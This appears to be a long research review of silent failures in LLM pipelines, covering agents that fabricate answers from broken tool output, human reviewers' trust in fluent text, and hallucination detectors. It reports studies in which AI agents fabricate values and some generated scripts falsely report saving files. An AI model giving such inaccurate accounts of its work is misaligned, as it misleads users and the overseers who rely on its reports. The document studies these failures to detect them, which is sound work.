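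A fault is easier to notice when it stops the parser than when it produces plausible text. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Guanghan Wu, 2025) studies a pipeline in which models write code for small devices. Some open models mixed explanations with code or offered several alternatives, and the parser failed on this output.

Morabito and Wu's pipeline also produced a less obvious fault, in which a model wrote the faulty step itself. Some generated scripts loaded and analyzed a dataset and printed a success message, but never saved the result. Some even reported the path of a file that did not exist. The pipeline accepted the report and continued, and the next component failed when it tried to open the file. Morabito and Wu recommend checking that each output file exists. Without that check, the failure appears one step after its cause, and a later step that only summarized the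 log would have repeated the false report of success.

A pipeline can also lose the cause of an error as the message passes from one component to the next. On two consecutive days, Wu's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which says only that one server got an unusable response from another. The actual problem was that the main model provider was unavailable and daytime jobs had used up the free quota of the backup. The backup's response explained this, but the explanation disappeared in three steps:

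- The adapter wrapped the response in a generic 502 error.
- The next component, a proxy, never read the body of that error.
- The program that had made the request kept only the code and its standard description.

In this case, a person received an alert with no usable information. In an agent system, the recipient may be another model, which would have to come up with a cause itself if it received only an error code. An explicit statement that the quota had run out would at least give it the true cause.

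### Five classes of silent failure

Wu groups the incidents by how each error escaped notice.

| Class | Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirk | Correct code meets unexpected behavior in the operating system or another program | 1 | A messaging app folds long messages at an undocumented length |
| B. Wrong design assumption | The code assumes a file location, format or input that the live system does not match | 4 | A parser expects the same number of lines for every item |
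| C. Swallowed or diluted error | A component discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota becomes "Bad Gateway" |
| D. Chained fabrication | The system turns polluted context into confident false output | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| E. Omission or blind spot | Somebody skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | Nobody adds a finished job to the scheduler |

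Class A also includes six smaller events within other incidents. The classes overlap more than the counts show, because fabrications usually begin with a fault from another class. The "platform crisis" involved a character that the code was not written to handle and an error that the pipeline did not report, but it counts once, under D.

Class E includes the longest silent failure, in which backups to an external drive kept failing for 60 days. The Mac's security system was blocking the backup job and several of the tools the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded the empty results as normal. No language model was involved in that error, but it resembles the one in the "platform crisis", where software also stored the result of a failed operation as if it were a finding.

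Most silent failures in this system produced no false text. Wu (2026) labels 24 incidents, including the original 22, in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a follow-up from October. Sixteen of them left no user-facing text to examine. These include skipped deployment steps, blocked operations and programs that stopped without an alert.

### What happens when researchers break the tools

Four fabrications in one system cannot show how often bad input leads to false output. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by making tools fail on purpose. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had another route to the answer. They graded the final answers as correct, as fabricated (stating a wrong or unsupported value) or as honest failures, which included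 reports that the data was unavailable.

Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in fabrication, with rates ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Fabrication was most common, at 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data and reported no error. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. In one run with partial data, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

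These comparisons involve different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a test that kept the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the message. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message does not always stop a weaker model from fabricating an answer.

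Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference they found is small. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%, so neither predicts the outcome of a single run well.

The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without flagging a problem or trying again, and builds its answer on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values cut fabrication after refused access from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. This is probably because an agent adding up half the rows is not inventing anything and has no error message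 to report. Reasoning in writing before each action did help, as fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed this step.

The fault may also lie in an outside service. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests of 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from services such as literature and gene databases. Each API received requests with plausible mistakes, and eleven answered at least one with a success code and a result that did not match the request. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which was up to 691 times too large. On NCBI, a US biomedical service, a search for human records needs the term "human[orgn]". A program that sends "organism=human" instead may get a count that covers every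 species.

Dip and colleagues tested how agents handle such results by building a catalog of 400 records and asking agents how many met two or three conditions. Seven open models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly when the catalog worked. When it silently mishandled part of the request, they reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. Three frontier models, all versions of GPT-5.6, did only slightly better, reporting a wrong count in 70.2% of runs.

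The test was hard because the catalog returned a count without the underlying records and gave the same wrong number every time. An agent couldn't find the fault by reading the records or repeating the question. It would have had to send different queries and compare the results. But real services can be just as misleading. When Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine real APIs, the agents answered wrongly in 89.8% of runs.

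### Comparison with gray failure

Engineers knew about faults that escape monitoring long before they built systems on language models. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as a situation in which at least one application observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. An "application" here can be a program or a person who uses the system. The definition picks out one of four combinations:

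| | Application observes no problem | Application observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor observes no problem | No failure, or a hidden minor fault | Gray failure |
| Monitor observes a problem | Early warning | Failure visible to both, such as a crash |

A simple case involves a heartbeat, a message that a component regularly sends to a monitor to show it is running. If the part of a server that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the monitor reports the server as healthy even though customers get no response.

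Something similar happened on Azure with virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. Some lost most of their network access, for example because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats still reached the monitor through the physical machine that hosted them, bypassing the broken connection. The monitor therefore detected no fault, and repairs began only after a user complained.

Wu describes fail-plausible failure as the successor to gray failure and considers it worse. In a gray failure, monitoring misses the problem, but the user notices it because a page won't load or a file won't open. In a fail-plausible failure, the service looks normal to the user. For example, the digest about the "platform crisis" came in the usual form, and its text gave no sign of the error.

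As long as the user accepts the digest, neither the user nor the monitor detects a problem, so the incident belongs in the top left cell of the table. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, it becomes a gray failure only when the user starts to doubt the digest. Their proposed remedy is to bring what the monitor measures closer to what the application experiences, for instance by measuring network traffic inside the virtual machine. That works on Azure because the customer's view is accurate, but a monitor that assessed the digest as a trusting user does would still report no problem.

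## What human reviewers catch and miss

When a pipeline turns a fault into fluent text, the reader may be the only check left. In experiments, casual readers are poor at catching such faults. Yet in Wu's personal-assistant system, people reading the output as users found about 70% of the silent failures that were discovered, while the automated checks reported no problem. These users knew what the system was supposed to send them and saw its output daily.

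### Good prose and apparent competence

Readers often judge what a writer knows by how well the writer writes. This fails with language models, which write fluently whether or not the content is correct. It has some value with people, since someone who explains a subject clearly has usually studied it.

Marianna de Sa Siqueira and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied a chatbot's fluency and accuracy separately. *Wygadany chatbot łatwo wciska kit* (2026), an article from Nauka w Polsce, the Polish Press Agency's science service, describes the experiment. Each participant saw one of four versions of a conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot wrote either in natural, flowing sentences or in short, factual ones, and its answers were either correct or subtly wrong. The researchers had screened participants for basic knowledge of the subject.

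In one study, participants gave the highest ratings to a chatbot that was fluent and correct. They rated a fluent chatbot with wrong answers as intelligent and pleasant as a curt one with correct answers. About 80% of participants noticed no errors. Barbara Müller, a co-author, thinks readers automatically credit elegant text with intelligence and assume they don't need to check it.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes the result by calling the two chatbots equally credible. However, a general impression of a chatbot differs from belief in each of its statements. The 80% figure shows that most people with some knowledge of a subject can miss subtle errors, but it does not show that fluency was the reason, because it combines the fluent and curt versions.

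*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment that measured belief more directly. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, written in a more or a less conversational style. Participants were more likely to find the information credible when the style was more conversational, even when it was blatantly false. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Because everyone received false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything.

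*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed with a chatbot's incorrect answers more often when its manner was warm.

### Advice in place of "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right should say so, then look it up or pass it to someone who can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people admit ignorance when an AI offers them a wrong answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

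The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions so that the model would answer incorrectly, and it nearly always did. Deference to bad advice shows up as errors, whereas blind deference to good advice is hard to distinguish from sensible use of it. Because the questions were chosen this way, the results do not measure the effect of AI help in general. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often got the others right.

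In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, but neither gained nor lost money for declining.

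| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: also asks for confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: repeats the payment rule at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: shows the advice automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
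| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The remaining answers were wrong, so in Study 4, without payment, about 38% of answers were wrong without AI and 92% with it. Most of the increase replaced "I don't know", but about 20 percentage points replaced correct answers. Some participants evidently gave up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the one on the screen.

Participants in Study 2 were more confident but less accurate with AI. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of questions answered correctly. With AI, average confidence was 76, but only 10% of answers were correct. Once reviewers have read a model's answer, their confidence is therefore a poor guide to which outputs need checking.

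Paying participants for accuracy helped a little, raising the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments when AI was available. (One sentence in the paper says that payment helped when AI was unavailable, but the data beside it show the reverse.) When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, those who were paid asked less often. In Study 3, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Participants in Study 4 could not avoid the advice, so the paid ones must have overruled it more often. Payment also made participants somewhat more willing to decline, except in Study 2, where the researchers had explained the payment rule only once.

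Even so, paid participants answered far too often. Under this payment rule, answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. In Study 3, the rates in the table imply an average loss of about six cents a question with AI and half a cent without it, while declining all six questions would have avoided any loss.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants whose usual assistant is mostly right might reasonably have expected the same of this one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct. They attribute the effect to mere access to AI, but participants in Study 2 who were free to ignore it and had no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so nearly all of them had read the wrong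 answers. The researchers also counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, so their figures measure how often people declined to answer rather than how often they felt doubt.

Study 4 is the closest of the five experiments to reviewing a pipeline's output, because the answer is already on the screen when the person starts thinking about the question.

### How the failures in Wu's system came to light

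Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the 22 silent failures by reading messages the system had sent. Others appeared only when the software ran on the Mac where it normally operates, which is stricter than the development environment. Partway through the study, Wu added a daily job in which a language model criticizes the previous day's output. This job found a growing number of failures, including one fabrication and two bugs in the job itself.

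Unit tests found almost none, but this is partly a matter of definition, since the study covers only faults that reached the live system.

Wu's examples of remarks that led to discoveries are "this digest looks shallow", "why two windows?" and a complaint that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The readers noticed that something was thin, split in the wrong place or missing. They had not spotted a false statement and did not need to check any facts. This also explains how people could find so many failures in a system where most silent failures left no false text, because a missing message is obvious to someone who expects it.

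Wu turned this kind of reading into a weekly review. For 30 minutes, the reviewer looks at the system's output as a user would and may not write any code. The review covers four aspects:

- alert noise, or how many alerts are unnecessary
- push latency, the delay before a message arrives
- information density, or how much a message tells the reader for its length
- response quality

According to Wu, this review continued to find more problems than the automated checks did. Wu does not explain why reviewers may not code during the review, but the rule presumably keeps them from spending the half hour on the first bug. Response quality is the only part of the review that could include checking whether a statement is true, so the review is better suited to catching broken deliveries than well-written falsehoods.

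Wu warns against treating the 70% as a constant, because it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The operator had also designed the system and knew what each job was for. Few people who receive a summary from a company's pipeline know that much about it.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

In Wu's study, readers caught about 15 of the 22 failures that somebody eventually found, or 70%. This is not recall, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed. Readers could have missed most of them. With a hypothetical 53 unnoticed failures, for example, they would have caught 15 of 75, or 20%.

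Wu's readers also had more time and more chances to notice a fault than the Radboud participants, who each saw one conversation. The failures in Wu's study lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. If a reader has a 20% chance of noticing a recurring fault each day, and the days are independent, the chance of noticing it within a week is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. Real days are not fully independent, because a reader who has accepted a strange format once may get used to it. A fabrication that appears only once, like the digest about a "platform crisis", gives the reader only one chance to notice it.

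What reviewers expect also affects which errors they catch. Someone who knows that a digest should arrive every evening and roughly what it should contain can check the output against that knowledge, but a participant who does not know the color of a film team's uniform has nothing to check the advice against. Attentiveness alone is not enough, since Wu's operator did not notice for weeks that the review consisted of leftover headings.

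### Review practices with evidence behind them

Warnings do little unless they lead people to check the information. Liao and Sundar showed each participant one of four things: an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button they had to click to continue, an optional button, or nothing. McVerry reports that the icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, so the required button is a fairer test of whether checking itself lowers trust. Tibor Bosse, another of the Radboud researchers, also doubts that a disclaimer at the start of a chat solves the problem, and wants companies to make a chatbot's uncertainty visible in its answers, Nauka w Polsce reports.

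Leaving checking to individual choice is also risky. Yazan and colleagues found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked, while others never did. A team that only makes a tool available will therefore get very uneven review, depending on who is on duty. Assigning particular outputs to particular people and requiring a recorded check would reduce that variation.

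Some evidence also supports holding reviewers responsible for accuracy. Besides their own results on payment, Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids. They paid participants small amounts and leave open whether larger stakes or a reviewer's reputation would have a stronger effect.

A second AI system can help, but it is not an independent check. Yazan and colleagues found that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, though this may partly reflect the kind of person who seeks a second opinion. Models can also fail on the same question, as the three stronger models did with the vehicle in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

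The evidence for the weekly review comes from one system, with no comparison group. But the review takes little effort and covers failures that fact-checking cannot detect, such as a message that never arrives. A written list of what each job should deliver, and when, would give a reviewer who did not build the system some of the knowledge that Wu's operator had.

Checking the sources before reading the prose is a reasonable precaution, but the experiments at Radboud and those of Marcoccia and colleagues did not test it. The argument for it is indirect, based on the finding that people given a ready-made answer become more confident and less willing to say "I don't know". A reviewer should therefore form a view of the evidence first. A reviewer of the "platform crisis" digest would have opened the stored signals, which were plainly error messages, before reading the analysis built on them.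 For a cited claim, the reviewer would read the relevant passage, write down what it supports, and then compare that note with the model's sentence.

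## Detecting errors from the model's own signals

Few teams can check the evidence behind every output by hand, so they use detectors to choose which outputs a person should examine. The simplest detectors need no source documents or databases. They look for signs of uncertainty in the model, such as low stated confidence, low probabilities for the words it chose, or different answers to the same question. They assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. This is true often enough to be useful, but some errors show none of these signs, so the detectors miss them.

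### Stated confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model how sure it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and flag the answer if the number is low. This works with any chat model because it needs only text. It fails when the model gives almost every answer a high number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right only about 82% of the time. It rated its confidence at 90 or more on almost all its answers, so a threshold of 90 would have flagged very few of the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

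*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 questions by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a random guesser who states their true chance of being right. On four-option questions, that guesser would state 25% every time and score about 0.19, while a model that was right 75% of the time but always stated 98% confidence would score 0.24. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, and two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better.

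Training can make stated confidence more informative. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalizes overconfident errors. After this training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They scored these decisions by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two choices and averages the results. On math problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 with prompting alone and 0.80 after reinforcement learning, with no loss of problem-solving ability. On science questions, it improved from 0.42 to 0.64. By contrast, fine-tuning the same model on "solve" or "delegate" labels alone left it with only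 13% of its original ability on math.

### Token probabilities

The pieces of text that a model writes are called tokens. If the software exposes their probabilities, a detector can average the logarithms over the *T* tokens of an answer:

ℓ = (1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ

Perplexity is e^(−ℓ). It equals 1 when the model gives every chosen token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

Suppose a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and answers "KRAS G12D" in four tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.55. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, so the error is in the last token. The answer's perplexity is about 1.17. If the same uncertain token appears in a 40-token sentence whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.99, the perplexity falls to about 1.025, although the mistake is the same. Using the lowest token probability instead of the average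 avoids this dilution, but a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the sentence differently.

A related method, self-evaluation, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false. The detector uses the probability that the model assigns to "False", not the reply itself. This probability can indicate some uncertainty even when the model would always reply "True".

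Providers of closed models may not expose token probabilities. A developer can run the answer through a separate open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result then measures the second model's uncertainty. A small model may assign a low probability to a fact that a large model has learned well.

### Agreement among repeated samples

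Asking the same question several times requires only text, though each extra answer costs another model call. The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in their 2024 paper, deals with this by comparing meanings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the calculation, which has five steps:

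1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in decoding for the answers to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second model usually makes this judgment.
3. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of answers in group *c*. Some versions weight each answer by its probability.
4. Compute *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).
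5. Flag the answer if *H* is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose that, out of ten answers about sotorasib, five mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and two name another protein. The three groups contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 to the entropy *H*, which is about 1.03. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree. If all ten answers are "KRAS G12D", which is wrong, there is one group with *p* = 1, and *H* is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0, so no threshold on *H* can separate the two cases.

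SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, applies the same idea to individual sentences. It generates several more responses to the same prompt and tests whether they support or contradict each sentence of the original. If seven of ten extra responses contradict the sentence giving a person's birth year and none contradicts the sentence giving their profession, the first sentence scores 0.7 and the second 0. These separate scores show which parts of a long answer are doubtful, which a single score would not. Like semantic entropy, the method misses the error if every response repeats the same wrong year.

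Models repeat the same error often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3 8B answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share with zero entropy must be at least that high, because answers that repeat the same error in different words also form a single group.

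In a long response, the signal may also fade after the first error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for those that began a run, and there were nearly four times as many of the later claims. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model's uncertainty rises when it invents something, but the invention then becomes part of the text, and the model can continue fluently from it. The figures exclude correct claims, so they do not show how many of the later errors a detector would miss, but they are a reason to check the sentences after a flagged claim, even if the detector passed them.

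### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an output is wrong. To build one, a developer collects outputs, labels them right or wrong, records the hidden states and fits the classifier. A logistic regression, for example, learns a weight for each number and converts the weighted sum into a probability of error. Running a trained probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states.

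Probing requires full access to the model and a set of labeled outputs. A replacement model needs a new probe because its hidden states have a different meaning. A probe may also learn features of its training questions that are unrelated to truth, which makes it less reliable on a new subject.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so it needs no labels for right and wrong. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need repeated sampling, but semantic entropy, its training target, is zero for an error that the model always repeats.

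### How the methods compare

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It left out responses in which the model declined to answer, so detecting an "I don't know" could not raise a detector's score. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models for six detectors. The supervised probe is SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states.

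| Detector | Answering questions | Summarizing | Calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68–0.77 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.60–0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Supervised probe | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.86–0.93 |

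The probe did best on questions and tool calls, but no method was reliable on summaries. The test also favored the probe, because Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. A live pipeline may receive questions unlike any in the training set. Access to hidden states did not guarantee a good result. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.66, the same as methods that use only text and methods that use probabilities.

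Perplexity beat semantic entropy in 25 of the 30 comparisons where Li and colleagues report both, even though perplexity needs only one answer and semantic entropy used five. Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for a single-answer measure on math problems, where the lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76 and semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75. Generating extra answers is therefore not always worth the computation.

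These figures for semantic entropy are much lower than those in some other tests, partly because the mix of errors affects the result. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They compared each kind of error with correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.

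| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy scores low in the last column almost by definition, because an error that the model always repeats has an entropy of about zero. The other rows are more informative, because token probabilities and probes do not depend on disagreement between samples but still did worse on self-consistent errors.

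If a detector is tested on several kinds of error against the same set of correct answers, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. For example, if semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.48 on self-consistent ones, and the errors were split evenly between the two, it would score 0.68 overall. A published AUROC may therefore depend as much on the mix of errors in the test as on the detector.

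A second model can help detect errors that a model's own signals miss. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the original probe's. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model can be open even if the first is closed, because it only has to read the answer.

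### Errors made with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (February 2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer even though it can give the right one. These differ from cases where a model repeats a false statement it learned in training. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Gemma 2 27B.

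The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then repeated each question after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest first tokens
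- semantic entropy

Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, each measure classed between 10% and 40% of the errors as "certain".

One of the two introductions contained deliberate typing mistakes and suggested that a mediocre result would be good enough, so it may have encouraged errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the work in *HACK* (October 2025) with 56 prompts that were more natural and got a similar result. The models made 9% to 43% of their errors with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

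These percentages are shares only of the errors that a model made despite knowing the answer. With a set of ten natural prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they knew. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that high-certainty errors affected at most about 5% of those questions. For a detector, the share of errors matters more than the share of questions, because it implies a recall of 57% to 91% on these errors at the best available threshold.

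High-certainty errors also tended to occur on the same questions across prompt styles, so they were not just measurement noise. On one dataset, Mistral's high-certainty errors (by first-token probability) overlapped by 41% between pairs of prompt styles, compared with 14% for random sets of its errors of the same size.

Instruction tuning made token probabilities harder to use for detecting errors. In the February study, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for one version could therefore fail on the other. In the October study, probes lost less effectiveness on high-certainty errors than certainty-based methods did. A probe trained with extra examples of these errors did best.

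### Matching the signal to the error

Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used their re-elicitation labels, which depend on whether rewording a question corrects the error. Seven of the methods estimate uncertainty. These missed 23% of uncertain cases, 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable errors when the labels came from instructions that asked only for an answer.

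The results changed when the labels also took account of an instruction that let the model say "I don't know". The seven methods then missed 50.4% of the persistent errors, compared with 31% of uncertain cases and 36% of recoverable errors. The remaining persistent errors were those the model stated flatly even when it was allowed to decline.

The seven methods missed half of the persistent errors, but these made up only 4% of all errors at that point. In every 100 errors, the methods missed roughly 2 persistent ones and 23 recoverable ones. Their results varied widely (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points), so the average is a poor guide to any one method.

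Kim and colleagues conclude that such detectors mainly find expressed uncertainty, which readers can already see. Their data are also consistent with a more favorable interpretation. The added instruction mostly shifted persistent errors into the uncertain category, but the detectors saw only the original question, so in most of these cases the response they scored was probably an unhedged error. If so, the detectors were finding confident errors on questions where the model would have admitted ignorance if invited to.

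Kim and colleagues grouped the seven methods by the signal each uses. Verbal signals were best at detecting uncertain cases and worst at detecting persistent errors, because a flat statement contains no hedging. Hidden-state signals were best at detecting persistent errors, and consistency between samples was most useful for correcting recoverable errors. This ranking is tentative because each group had only two to four methods and some methods belonged to more than one group.

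Rewording a question is different from repeating it. A persistent error may vary from one sample to the next, as when a model names a new wrong drug target every time. Simhi and colleagues studied errors with the opposite pattern, in which the model was certain of a wrong answer to one prompt but could answer correctly with a different prompt. Errors can therefore be classified by whether they persist when the question is reworded and whether they vary when it is repeated, which gives four cases.

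| | Some rewording brings out the right answer | No rewording does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples disagree | Semantic entropy can flag the error, and rewording may correct it | Semantic entropy can flag the error, but correcting it takes outside knowledge |
| Repeated samples agree | Semantic entropy misses the error, but rewording may expose it | Semantic entropy misses the error, so detection depends on probes, another model or outside evidence |

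For the lower left case, a detector could sample answers to several wordings of the question instead of repeating the same wording. The samples may still agree on a wrong answer, because recoverable questions often get few right answers.

Combining signals can also improve error detection. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured how strongly a model hedged and compared this with its semantic entropy. The two were only moderately correlated. A simple classifier that used both had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The gain ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.22, but where it was largest, hedging alone did as well as the classifier.

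Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that controls hedging. Shifting the hidden states along this direction when semantic entropy was high reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident errors fell from 32% to 22%, but refusals rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell from 49% to 46%.

None of these signals shows whether the model's input was sound. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, the agent that added up only half the rows could have reached the same wrong total every time and assigned a high probability to every digit.

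### From small models to large ones

Most of the evidence on token probabilities, semantic entropy and probes comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Researchers can run these models cheaply and inspect their hidden states. The detector scores may not hold for the much larger models that many pipelines use, but some of the weaknesses seem to persist as models grow.

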